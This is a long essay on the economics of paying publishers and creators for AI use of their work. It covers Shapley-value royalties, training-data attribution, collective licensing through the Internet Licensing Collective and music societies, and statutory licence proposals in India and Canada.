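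The remedy doesn't stop copying. If the first publisher posts a duplicate of each of its articles, it has four of the six articles and again collects two-thirds. It could profit just as much by copying the other publisher's articles. The developer can remove exact duplicates before training, but a rewritten article is harder to catch. Lee and colleagues say that combining a general defence against copying with protection against splitting remains an open problem.

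### Cheaper estimates for large models

Most recent research avoids retraining. During training, each document shifts the model's parameters a little in some direction. Attribution methods compare that direction with the one that would make a given output more likely. If the two are similar, the document probably contributed to the output.

This can now be done with large models. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) traced the outputs of a 70-billion-parameter model to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran several methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four high-end graphics chips, although this was a speed test with only 512 short training passages.

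Researchers check estimates of a document's contribution by removing the document, retraining the model and measuring what changes. They then compare the ranking of documents by estimated contribution with the ranking by measured change. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Study | Model | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---:|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.85 |
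| Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* | GPT-2 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 | 0.40 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the tests differed. Li and colleagues' method, for example, uses only the finished model, while the others follow the whole course of training. The second and third rows show ranges because the tests varied how far each training step moved the parameters. Smaller steps gave better estimates.

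This check is too expensive to run on the largest models. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues used indirect checks instead. In one, another AI rated the relevance of the top-ranked training example from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.9. They have not tested their method on the much larger collections used in a model's initial training, where most publishers' work would be.

Royalties need less precision than these tests require, because an owner with thousands of documents is paid for the total, and random errors in individual scores would partly cancel out. Consistent errors would not cancel out, and overlap between documents seems to cause them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. When a single document stated each fact, a widely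 used method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact in different words, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. Keyword search did far better, helped by the distinctive names in the test.

The failure may be fixable. Most methods average over a whole document, although only a few words state the fact. Yu and colleagues raised the success rate by 35 to 72 percentage points by focusing on those words and changing how the methods scored them. But many of these methods estimate what would happen if a single document were removed, and even a perfect estimate would share leave-one-out's weakness when several publishers report the same news.

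*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) estimates Shapley values directly by adding up each document's contribution at every training step, with almost no extra computing time. However, the developer must choose before training starts which outputs to score, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. A royalty scheme would therefore have to rely on a sample of the questions the developer expected users to ask.

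The original version also assumed a simpler training procedure than most developers use. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same data with two common optimisers (the rules that turn a model's errors into changes in its parameters). The two sets of Shapley values were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. Their corrected method tracks measured contributions closely and slows training by about 5%. But if the low correlation holds for large models, an owner's royalty could change completely because an engineer chose a different optimiser.

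### Developers can influence the scores

A developer that pays royalties based on attribution scores would save money if the scores shifted towards material it doesn't have to pay for. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could cause this shift without breaking any rules. They trained a very small model on 20 books, treating 15 as royalty-earning and five as free. Ordinary further training then cut the combined royalties for the 15 books by 62.5% under one attribution method and 16.7% under another. The developer didn't need to falsify any data or know which method the auditor would use.

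An AI judge still matched the model's writing to the right book, and more often than before. But the model's accuracy in predicting the next character in the authors' books fell from 68% to 48%, so the developer saved on royalties partly by accepting a worse model. The tests used a model with 11 million parameters and a rule that pays the top-ranked passages equally, so the effect on a commercial product could be much smaller or larger. Shapley royalties based on full retraining might be harder for a developer to reduce in this way, if the auditor trained every version the same way as the released model.

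Checking the scores independently would require access to the training data, the training procedure and a lot of computing power, which outsiders don't have for the largest models. Without such a check, owners would have to trust calculations made by the company that owes them money. Even a correctly calculated score wouldn't settle who has a right to be paid. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) warns that scores "alone do not establish copying or entitlement to compensation".

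### Whether better work earns more

Suppose A improves its work in the two-owner example so that it adds one more bit to every group. Its Shapley value rises from 2.5 to 3.5 and its share from 62.5% to 70%. What that is worth depends on whether the developer's revenue grows:

| | A receives | B receives | Developer keeps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before, revenue of $100 | $31.25 | $18.75 | $50.00 |
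| Better work, revenue still $100 | $35.00 | $15.00 | $50.00 |
| Better work, revenue of $125 | $43.75 | $18.75 | $62.50 |

If revenue stays the same, A's gain comes entirely from B, as in other revenue pools. If revenue rises in proportion to the total value, A gets half of the extra $25 and B loses nothing. The scheme then passes the third test, whether better content earns more, but the reward is less than the full gain. For the publisher in the first section, spending 10 on reporting that added 20 to the developer's earnings would be worthwhile only if β were above 50%.

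Treating identical work equally also rewards duplication. A reporter alone at a court hearing gets full credit for the facts she supplies. If a second paper sends someone to the same hearing, or rewrites her story, it gets half of her royalty although the model has learned nothing new. Leave-one-out would rightly give the second paper no reason to duplicate her work, but if the paper did so anyway, neither of them would be paid.

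New work also earns nothing under this scheme until the developer trains a model on it. By then, most readers have lost interest in news such as a council vote. *Market Design for AI* notes that research on Shapley values for data studies how to divide credit within a fixed dataset, while the paper itself studies how new data gets made.

Shapley royalties may also fail the second test, whether each side does better than its outside option. The formula measures what an owner's work adds to the AI but not the visits or sales the owner loses to it. Luo and colleagues compared equal payments with payments weighted by contribution in their model of a stock-photo site. Weighting shifted money towards the better creator. But if the weaker creator's pictures did little to improve the AI, her payment might not cover the cost of staying on the site after the AI had taken her sales. In that case she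 would leave and withdraw her pictures from training, whereas an equal split could keep her on the site.

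## Why separately negotiated prices can be too low

Royalty formulas divide money after people have done the work, but how much work they do depends on the price they expect. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani model how an AI firm sets that price. They find that creators earn too little when AI firms can use their work for free, and that giving creators a strong right to refuse doesn't fix this, even if negotiating costs nothing.

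In the model, the best answer to a user's question is a number, such as how many people attended a march. Each creator's work estimates that number with some error, and the work's precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Creators can reduce their errors by working harder, but each improvement costs more than the last. A single AI firm offers each creator a price per unit of effort, combines their work into one estimate and earns more when that estimate is more precise.

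With free use, the price is zero and creators produce nothing. That prediction is too pessimistic for a newspaper, which can still sell to readers, but it may be about right for material that people make mainly to train AI. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that a firm with a legal right to free use might pay in advance for work it wanted.

### What a second report adds

Suppose two reports have the same precision, k, and their errors have a correlation of r. Averaging them cancels only the part of the errors that they don't share, so together they have a precision of

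2k / (1 + r).

If r is 0, the second report adds k, as much as the first. If r is 0.8, the pair is worth 1.11k and the second report adds only 0.11k. For N reports, the formula in the January 2026 draft of the paper is Nk / (1 + (N − 1)r), which gives these values as multiples of k:

| Number of reports | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
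| 20 | 20.00 | 1.90 | 1.23 |

At a correlation of 0.8, no number of reports is worth more than 1.25k.

Overlap therefore lowers the price, but a low price isn't always too low, because a twentieth account of the same football match adds little. In the January draft, the price that is best for creators and the AI firm together is 1 / (1 + (N − 1)r) per unit of precision. For two creators, this price falls from 1 to 0.56 as r rises from 0 to 0.8. The AI firm pays exactly half of it at both values of r.

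In the July version, the firm's market power alone causes this shortfall, while overlap affects which creators bear most of it. This corrects the January draft, which attributed the shortfall to overlap as well. Overlap has a larger role in research on personal data. *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition* (2021) finds that it lets a platform of any size pay less for data. But selling personal data can also expose other people, whereas creators in this model lose no privacy or readers when someone else sells.

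### How a single buyer holds down the price

Suppose a reporter's work overlaps with nobody else's, and each unit of it is worth $100 to the AI firm. Her cost of making one more unit rises by $10 with every unit she makes. At a price of $100 per unit, she would make 10 units, and the firm would pay her the entire $1,000 it gained.

At $50, she makes 5 units. The firm gains $500, pays her $250 and keeps $250, which is the most it can earn at any single price per unit. She makes a profit of $125, so she accepts. But her work is now worth only $375 more than it costs to make, compared with $500 before, so the low price has lost $125 that the two sides could have shared.

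A right to refuse doesn't help the data owner much, because the firm is the only buyer and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If she refuses, she gets nothing.

### The originality penalty

To compare original and conventional work, Dai and colleagues divide each creator's error into two parts. One is her own, which she can reduce with effort. The other comes from a convention or bias that many creators share, and effort doesn't remove it.

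Suppose 100 writers with the same costs as the reporter all rely on one press release. Their first few units are worth nearly $100 each, but everything they write can never be worth more than $1,000 in total, because it all repeats the release's mistakes. Solving the model for this case gives:

| | Best amount of work | Amount the AI firm buys | Value at the best amount | Value of what it buys |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
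| The original reporter | 10 units | 5 units | $1,000 | $500 |
| The 100 writers together | 40 units | 30.5 units | $800 | $753 |

The reporter does half as much work as would be best, while the writers do about three-quarters. Her larger shortfall is the originality penalty. She still earns far more per unit than they do ($50 against about $3), but her price is further below its best level than theirs is.

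The firm saves money by buying less because it can then pay a lower price for every unit. Each unit it gives up from the reporter costs it $100, whereas the writers' remaining units become more valuable as it cuts back, so it soon stops cutting back with them. Dai and colleagues prove that highly original creators always do about half the best amount of work. In a very large market of equally conventional creators, the amount of work approaches 79% of the best amount.

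The proof does not cover creators whose work is so conventional that the firm would use it only to cancel the shared error. In one of the paper's examples with such a creator, the creator with original work does 69% of the best amount and the conventional creator does 49%.

The penalty also depends on whether effort can reduce the errors creators share. In the main version of the January draft it can, and every creator puts in exactly half the best amount of effort, however original she is. A writer working from a press release might correct its mistakes by phoning the company to check, but not by polishing the prose. The penalty is therefore most plausible where conventional creators can't easily correct the errors they share.

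### The curse of precision

Dai and colleagues also describe a "curse of precision" that can develop over time as creators start to use AI in their own work. As the model improves, conventional creators rely on it more and their errors become more alike. Their work then adds less to the next model, which lowers the price the AI firm will pay. If original creators leave because of that price, later models get worse.

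The price stays low because the firm pays everyone the same amount per unit. Suppose that nine in ten units come from conventional creators and add almost nothing, while each original unit is worth at most $100. The average unit is then worth at most about $10, so the firm won't pay more than that. A higher price would attract some original creators but, by assumption, an even larger proportion of conventional ones, which would lower the average.

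If all the original creators leave and their old work goes out of date, the model's precision has a ceiling, K, given by

K(σ² + λK)β² = 1.

Here σ² is the variance of the shared error without AI, λ is how much that variance grows with each unit of the model's precision, and β is how strongly the error affects conventional work. If σ² and β are both 1 and nobody relies on AI, the model's precision cannot exceed 1, however much conventional writing there is. If λ is 2, that limit falls to 0.5.

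Unlike in the model collapse experiments described earlier, people still write all the training material here, but they lean on AI while doing so.

The prediction depends heavily on the assumption that the firm pays a single price for all work. Dai and colleagues concede that if the firm could recognise original work and pay more for it, original creators would not leave in this way. They think originality is hard to verify when a firm buys in bulk, which is true of a crawl of the whole web but less so of a licence with one newspaper. They also assume that the firm considers only its immediate profit, and they don't prove that the price falls far enough to drive out every original creator. Their model also leaves out substitutes for human work, such as the tests that let AI practise programming.

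### An intermediary with a two-part fee

As a remedy, *Market Design for AI* proposes an intermediary that negotiates for all creators at once and charges a two-part fee. The first part is a price per unit that gets creators to do the best amount of work. At that price, $100 in the reporter's case, the AI firm would earn nothing from the work and would have no reason to sign. So the fee also includes a fixed sum, which either side may pay the other, to divide the gain between them.

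The result depends on what the firm can do if it rejects the deal. The table shows combined totals for the reporter and the 100 writers, rounded to the nearest $10. It assumes that the intermediary costs nothing to run and that the two sides split the gain from a deal equally.

| | Separate prices | Intermediary, separate deals still possible | Intermediary, no separate deals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
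| AI firm's profit | $910 | $980 | $610 |
| Creators' profit | $170 | $240 | $610 |
| Total | $1,080 | $1,220 | $1,220 |

In the middle column, everyone can go back to separate prices if the talks fail, so both sides gain. In the last column, the creators have agreed to sell only through the intermediary, so neither side gets anything without a deal. The creators do much better, but $300 of their gain comes from the firm. An intermediary can therefore increase the total and also win creators a larger share of it, and the firm has good reason to resist giving up that larger share.

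Creators then divide their part by contribution. The rule resembles the Shapley value, except that it increases everyone's work together, from nothing to the best amount, rather than adding creators one at a time. It credits each creator with what her work adds along the way, after costs. In the last column, the reporter gets 41% of the creators' profit, or $250, twice what she made before. Each writer gets $3.60, nearly eight times the earlier amount.

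The intermediary therefore removes the penalty on the reporter's effort, but most of the extra money goes to the writers. The reporter earns $1,000 at $100 a unit, minus $250 under the contract, while each writer receives a fixed $2.80 on top of the unit price. The January draft suggested a scheme that favoured original creators more, with a "diversity bonus" funded by a levy on everyone's usage income.

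### What the intermediary would need to know

Dai and colleagues assume that the intermediary knows every creator's costs, originality and outside option, and can observe the quality of their work. They describe this as a benchmark rather than a finished policy. A real intermediary could start from what readers already pay for similar work. If AI firms became the main buyers, it could no longer use those prices as a guide and would have to rely on the imperfect measures of contribution that Shapley royalties need.

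They also assume that the intermediary serves its members. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models an intermediary that trades in consumers' data for its own profit. When many people's data reveal much the same thing, the intermediary can profit from sharing that leaves consumers worse off. When the data are useful mainly in combination, it can fail to profit from sharing that would benefit consumers.

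The January draft warns that if the members run the intermediary, an ordinary majority could vote to abolish the bonus for original work. In the example above, the writers outnumber the reporter by 100 to 1. The draft considers giving more votes to members whose work is more distinctive, but then somebody would have to judge how distinctive each member's work is, and members would have even more reason to dispute the result.

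Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competing sellers who agree on a price may break it. Dai and colleagues think an intermediary would probably need a legal exemption. RadicalxChange's *two radical ways to share ai ownership* argues that fear of breaking the law already stops rights holders from organising. It proposes an exception that would let qualifying groups negotiate with large AI developers and go to binding arbitration if the talks stalled. Congress would not have to set a price or decide whether training is fair use. An arbitrator would still need much of the same information as the intermediary.

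### If several AI firms compete

Dai and colleagues model a single buyer and give no formal result for several. If two AI firms wanted exclusive use of the reporter's work, they would bid the price up towards $100 a unit, the most it was worth to the winner. That would remove most of the shortfall, but the losing firm's users would not have access to her reporting.

Most content licences let the owner sell the same work again, which makes competition less helpful. Suppose two firms have separate users and each gains $100 from a unit of the reporter's work. Each would like the other to pay for it. If each chooses its best price given what the other offers, both offer about $33. The reporter then earns about $67 a unit and makes about 6.7 units, up from 5 with a single buyer. But her work is now worth $200 a unit to the two firms together, so the best amount is 20 units, and she makes only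 a third of that.

If the two firms instead split the users one firm had before, each gains only $50 a unit and offers about $17. The reporter then makes 3.3 units, fewer than with a single buyer. Having more AI firms therefore helps creators if the firms compete for exclusive rights or bring in new users, but it can make things worse if they split the same users and each relies on the others to pay.

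### A percentage negotiated one owner at a time

Replacing the price per unit with a revenue share doesn't remove the AI firm's market power. If the firm offered the reporter a percentage of the revenue from her work, it would earn the most by choosing 50%, and she would again make 5 units. Both would earn more under a two-part revenue share in which the firm kept the first $300 and she received the rest. She would make 10 units and her profit would rise from $125 to $200, while the firm would earn $300 instead of $250. However, the firm would gain nothing from revenue above $300, so it would have little reason to promote her work or to report that revenue honestly.

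Separate negotiations are even harder for owners whose content overlaps. The model assumes that the firm announces all its prices at once. Suppose instead that it negotiates a percentage of revenue with each owner in turn, and can use the other owners' content if a deal fails. If two newspapers' reports have a correlation of 0.8, losing one of them costs the firm 10% of the revenue that the pair brings in, so neither can get more than 10%. With 20 such newspapers, the limit is 0.065% each, or 1.3% in total. Even the Shapley split described earlier gives 20 interchangeable owners a total of 4.8%.

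Some of the 20 papers might close at that price, and the survivors could then ask for more. Closures that removed only duplicated work would do little harm, but a paper that covers the same national stories as its rivals may also have the only reporter at the county court. If the 20 papers negotiated together, the AI firm would risk losing all the revenue their work brings in, instead of 0.065% of it.

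## Collective licences in search, in music and by law

Thousands of publishers are now trying to negotiate together through the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), a nonprofit that sells rights on its members' behalf. It launched on 12 November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. It was previously called the RSL Collective, after Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a website state how AI companies may use its pages and at what price. The ILC's first customer is Yahoo, which will pay to use members' work in its AI search engine, Scout (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

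*非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026) reports that publishers join the ILC for free, choose which licences to accept and keep any deals they already have. It puts the ILC's running costs at 10% of revenue or less. Before the ILC changed its name, its head of partnerships said a publisher could join one month and leave the next (Veseling, 2026, *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news*). These terms make joining almost risk-free, but they weaken the ILC as a negotiator because an AI company can still sign the most valuable members separately.

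### What Yahoo pays for

Yahoo pays for a blanket licence, a single licence that covers every work in a collection for one fee. The fee depends on what Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the ILC, calls "demand-side revenue", and the percentage rises as that revenue grows. Leeds told Guaglione that this leaves room for new companies.

The ILC's rates are not public. Suppose they were 2% of the first $100 million, 5% of the next $900 million and 10% of anything above that:

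| Licensee's revenue | Fee | Fee as a share of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|
| $20 million | $0.4 million | 2.0% |
| $1 billion | $47 million | 4.7% |
| $10 billion | $947 million | 9.5% |

A start-up could afford these terms more easily than a fixed fee of $50 million. But a company with $1 billion in revenue could cut its bill to $20 million by splitting into ten equal parts, so the contract would have to treat related companies as one.

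Leeds declined to say how much Yahoo is paying. The royalty-base problem also arises again, because it is unclear which revenue counts. Scout has left its trial phase and is now part of a rebuilt Yahoo Search, according to Editor and Publisher's *After delivering more than 3 billion answers, Yahoo Scout exits beta* (2026), so an advertisement on a results page could belong to the AI answer or to the ordinary links.

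Charging only the company that deals with users and advertisers would at least avoid counting the same money twice. Yahoo's Scout runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude and finds sources through Microsoft's Bing, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026). Suppose Yahoo earned $100 from Scout's answers and passed $20 to those two suppliers. A 15% royalty on all three companies' revenue would total $18, because the $20 would be counted twice, while the same royalty on Yahoo alone would total $15. But Yahoo's fee may pay for the pages Scout fetches and not for the work that went into training Claude.

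Yahoo is an unusual buyer because it is also a large publisher, and it backed the standard from the start, as RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) shows. In AdExchanger's *Yahoo Says Its AI Isn’t Bad For Publishers* (2026), the company complains that other answer engines take its content. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI or Google would accept similar terms.

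The sums may be small at first. Scout gave more than 3 billion answers between January and November. If each earned Yahoo 1 cent and the royalty were 15%, the ILC would collect $4.5 million, or about $1,500 per member on average. By the earlier estimate, an AI answer costs publishers between 0.23 and 0.78 cents in lost advertising. For a 15% royalty to cover that loss, Yahoo would have to earn at least 1.5 cents per answer at the low end of the estimate and 5.2 cents at the high end.

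### How the ILC divides the money

Yahoo pays according to its revenue, so its usage reports affect only how members split the money. Unlike a buyer in Cloudflare's Pay Per Use scheme, Yahoo gains nothing by hiding uses, though it might favour its own sites if they receive a share. Using another article doesn't raise the bill either, so Yahoo has no financial reason to make Scout choose a cheap source over a good one.

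Under the ILC's allocation rule, a publisher's share depends on how much of its content the AI product used and whether the product credited the publisher. According to a passage quoted in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026), content used to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results displayed with credit to AP.

If a fact check counted for one point and a displayed, credited passage for four, a county paper whose court report was used to confirm a conviction in 1,000 answers would earn as much as a site whose football scores were displayed in 250. Readers might well value the court report more. The rule makes more sense as compensation, since a detailed passage is more likely than a fact check to replace a visit to the publisher's site. The payments that compensate publishers for lost visits can therefore differ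 from those that reward good work.

### The 15% to 35% estimate

On the day of the ILC's launch, Mather Economics, which analyses data for publishers, estimated that collective licensing could pay publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue and that this market could be larger than American display advertising within three years. 久遠 describes the estimate as Mather's own analysis. Mather's customers would benefit if AI companies accepted the figure.

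Guaglione reports that Mather started from the annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and used an economic model that includes scaling laws for training data. A scaling law is a formula for how a model's errors decline as it gets more data, computing power or parameters. In one that Google DeepMind published in 2022, the part of the error that depends on data is proportional to

1 / D^0.28

where D is the amount of training text. If the owners of half the text withdrew it, this part of the error would rise by about 21%. If one owner with a thousandth of the text withdrew it, the rise would be about 0.028%. Five hundred such owners, each measured separately, would account for only 14%. A formula like this therefore gives owners a higher value when they bargain together.

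It is hard to get from a scaling law to a percentage of revenue. The law predicts a model's errors in guessing the next word, which may not match what customers will pay for. It also treats all text as interchangeable and doesn't cover grounding, which is what Yahoo is buying. Much of AI companies' income comes from tasks such as programming, to which most publishers contribute little. The estimate works better as an opening position in a negotiation than as a forecast.

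Others who sell or study these licences are more cautious. West, of the British collective Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), told Digiday that there was no way yet to calculate how much publishers could earn from AI licences. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the Australian site Man of Many, says in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that people who expect licensing to save publishers are "absolutely kidding themselves". He regards the News Corp deal as an exception that the rest of the industry has misread.

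### Can a company without profits pay a percentage?

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million. At Mather's percentages, it would have owed publishers between $2.6 billion and $6.0 billion for the quarter. If nothing else had changed, its operating loss would have been between $3.1 billion and $6.5 billion.

Anthropic could try to pass the cost on to its customers. To keep as much money after royalties as before, it would need 18% more revenue at the lower rate and 54% more at the higher one. Raising prices that much would drive some customers to competitors, especially to any that didn't pay royalties.

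A royalty on profits would be easier for AI companies to bear but would give publishers much less. Anthropic would have owed nothing for the quarter. A growing AI company can also avoid making a profit by spending its income on computing power for the next model. Publishers lose readers whether or not the AI company answering those readers' questions makes a profit, so revenue is the better measure for them.

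Music streaming shows that a company can pay out a large share of its revenue for years without being profitable. Spotify has paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to rights holders, and its investors covered its losses until it made its first full-year profit in 2024. But Spotify had nothing to sell without the record companies' catalogues, whereas an AI developer can still sell a programming assistant if newspapers refuse to license their work.

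A high percentage royalty does the most harm to products with thin margins. Suppose two AI products each earn $100 in revenue, and the computing for them costs $40 and $80. After a 15% royalty, they make $45 and $5. After a 35% royalty, the first makes $25 and the second loses $15, so the developer will probably withdraw it. Publishers then earn nothing from that product, and its users lose access to it.

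The ILC's rising percentage protects small companies from this, but large companies can be unprofitable too. Anthropic would pay the top rate in any such scheme and was still losing money. A contract could instead start all licensees at a low rate and raise it over several years. Alternatively, it could allow a deduction for computing costs, though this would give developers and publishers another figure to dispute.

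### AI licences from music societies

The ILC's founders took their model from music, where songwriters have licensed their work collectively for more than a century. A collecting society grants a blanket licence to a radio station or streaming service and divides the money among its members without trying to calculate what each song was worth to each listener.

Some of the divisions are conventions. British societies split online income between two rights, one for performing a song and one for copying it. PRS for Music's *Online Licensing* gives the performing right 25% of income from downloads, 50% from streaming and 75% from webcasts, and the copying right gets the rest. No experiment could establish that these percentages are correct. The rule works because both sides accept it and it costs almost nothing to apply.

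GEMA, the German society for songwriters and music publishers, proposed a licence for generative AI in September 2024. GEMA asks for 30% of a provider's net receipts from generating music, with a minimum payment, and a further share when people later use the generated music, for example as background music in a shop. The further share matters because an AI service might charge a few cents for a track that then plays in public for years.

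The 30% covers only the songs. Record companies hold separate rights in the recordings and have been making their own deals, such as Universal's with the AI music company Udio in October 2025. If the owners of recordings also demanded 30%, the service would have 40% left for computing, staff and everything else.

In September 2025, the Swedish society STIM introduced a licence that combines fees with a share of revenue. Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets people make songs with AI, was the first company to sign. STIM also requires technology that traces generated music back to the songs behind it, so the scheme will be a small test of the attribution methods described earlier.

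Start-ups that need a society's repertoire and can't afford a lawsuit are the easiest buyers to sign. GEMA has had to take larger companies to court. It sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and in November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them. European law allows some copying for automated analysis, but EIP, a law firm, says the decision suggests that training can fall outside that exception. Rulings like this could do more than the percentage itself to get large buyers to negotiate, because they make it riskier to go without a licence.

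Web content is harder to license than music. A radio station can list the songs it played, but AI developers have no such list for training. A summary on copyright scholar Sag's website mentions technical and economic reasons why the music model doesn't carry over to training language models. Leeds told Guaglione that "a song is a song is a song, and content is very different". Grounding is closer to music because its uses are easier to count.

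Music societies also have songwriters among their members, whereas the ILC pays publishers, which may or may not pass the money on. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, describes a study that considers two remedies: a levy on AI companies and a right to payment that authors would keep after signing away their copyright. A salaried reporter could benefit from a licence that keeps her newspaper in business, but a freelance illustrator who has sold a magazine all rights to her work does not depend on its income in the same way.

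### India's proposal for a compulsory licence

Voluntary collectives can license only the works their members agree to include. In December 2025, a committee appointed by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence. It would let AI developers train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access, and owners would not be able to refuse.

In return, developers would pay a percentage of the revenue from their AI products once they started selling them. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it. One central nonprofit would collect the money and pass it to organisations representing writers, musicians and other groups. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, dissented and asked that developers be allowed to train on content for free unless its owners opted out.

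The plan was a proposal in a consultation paper, and India would have to amend its Copyright Act to carry it out. The government has not set a percentage, so nobody can say yet whether creators would earn more than they do from private deals.

The strongest argument for such a licence is that it makes every work available without thousands of negotiations. In the European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), Peukert compares the licence set by law, which he favours, with free training, free training with an opt-out and a voluntary licensing market. He argues, as quoted by PYMNTS, that royalties at a rate set by a regulator would "create incentives for enough new creation to keep AI systems valuable over time". He also warns that a voluntary market could leave developers with too little training data.

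This argument holds only if the regulator chooses a reasonable rate. If the rate is too low, people produce less, as they would if a powerful buyer held the price down. If it is too high, developers withdraw some of their products. A regulator can correct a bad rate as evidence comes in, but it will hear mostly from companies and trade groups with money at stake.

Countries would also have to avoid charging a developer on the same revenue. If 20 countries each took 2% of a developer's worldwide revenue, together they would take 40%. Each country could instead charge a percentage of what the developer earned there, although a company selling online has some freedom over where it records its sales.

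### When a buyer can leave

Canada's Online News Act of June 2023 required large platforms to bargain with news organisations over the news on their services. Meta responded that August by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, which left it with no news to pay for. Google also threatened to remove news, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay one collective C$100 million a year.

The government had proposed a minimum payment of 4% of a company's worldwide revenue multiplied by Canada's share of the world economy. Officials expected about C$172 million a year from Google and C$62 million from Meta. Publishers received about 43% of the combined amount, all from Google.

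Publishers also lost readers. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that after a year news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Canadians kept using Facebook about as much as before. News was a small part of Meta's business there, while many publishers, especially local ones, had relied on Meta to reach their readers. As in Spain, where Google News closed, the law failed the second test for one side, because Meta did better by leaving than by paying.

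An AI company could respond to a royalty on grounding in the same way. Suppose it earned $100 in a country, of which $4 depended on local news. If using any local news meant paying 3% of all revenue there, the company would be $1 better off keeping the news than dropping it. At 5%, it would be $1 better off dropping the news, and publishers would then get neither the royalty nor any visits from links in the answers.

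Under India's proposal, a developer couldn't avoid the royalty by removing newspapers from its answers, because the royalty depends on selling a product trained on copyrighted work, whatever the product shows its users. The developer would have to stop selling in India or retrain its models without copyrighted work. Few large AI companies would give up a market of more than a billion people over a small percentage of the revenue from it, though a small developer might never enter.

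Some developers might even support stricter rules. Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* points out that AI companies also sell text that others can copy. In its invented example, an American company stands to lose $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper model trained on the answers of the company's own model. New rules would prevent this loss but require the company to pay $3 billion to the people whose work it used, leaving it $2 billion better off. But the company would gain more by lobbying only for the rule that protects its own output.

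### Cartels and regulated prices

The ILC faces a risk under antitrust law, as does any group of sellers that sets a joint price. Competition lawyers would notice the RSL Collective's statement at its 2025 launch that it could "establish fair market prices and strengthen negotiation leverage for all publishers", reported in Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*.

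The effect of a collective licence on prices depends on whether the works are substitutes or complements. Reports of the same speech in 20 newspapers are substitutes, and a joint price removes the competition among them. But if a developer needs medical, legal and news archives together, the archives are complements, and three separate owners may each demand most of the value. A single seller would ask for less in total, because too high a price would lose it sales of all three.

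*Market Design for AI* presents a theory of the intermediary in which a single powerful buyer pays too little for good work. This is another reason to allow some joint bargaining. A collective could correct the underpayment, or it could push the price too high.

American music law has dealt with the problem for decades. ASCAP, a society for songwriters and music publishers, has operated since 1941 under a court-supervised agreement with the Justice Department. Its members may still license their songs directly, and a judge can set the fee if ASCAP and a customer can't agree. In 1979, the Supreme Court ruled that a blanket licence was not automatically illegal price-fixing. The ILC's non-exclusive terms resemble ASCAP's, which may help it in court even though they weaken its bargaining position.

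In Britain, a tribunal can review a collective's prices. Out-Law News reported that, in a dispute between newspapers and Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, the tribunal set a rate intended to give owners "a fair share of the revenue generated by this service". The tribunal added that this revenue did not rise directly with the volume of copyright use.

The News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, takes a more cautious approach. It negotiated the legal terms of a deal with the AI company Bria, but each member signs its own contract, according to Digiday. Publishers save on legal fees and can decline the deal, but each must bargain alone over anything the standard contract doesn't settle.

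### The cost of paying small owners

Collectives can make licensing worthwhile for publishers too small to negotiate. PLS pays out about £50 million a year from existing licences, mostly for short extracts used by businesses and universities. That averages just over £10,000 per member, according to Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies*. The legal fees for one negotiation with an AI company could be higher than that.

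In March 2026, PLS opened a collective AI licence covering both training and grounding to publishers of all sizes (Tobitt, 2026, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*). If 3,000 publishers each negotiated with ten AI companies, they would need 30,000 contracts, compared with 3,010 through a collective.

The saving shrinks when a scheme covers everyone who has ever posted online. A pot of $100 million divided equally among 100 million pages comes to $1 a page, so the owner of three pages would get $3, which might be less than it costs to identify and pay her. Even in music, where there are far fewer works, ownership records are poor. When America's Mechanical Licensing Collective began work in 2021, streaming services handed it $424 million in royalties that they had been unable to match to songwriters.

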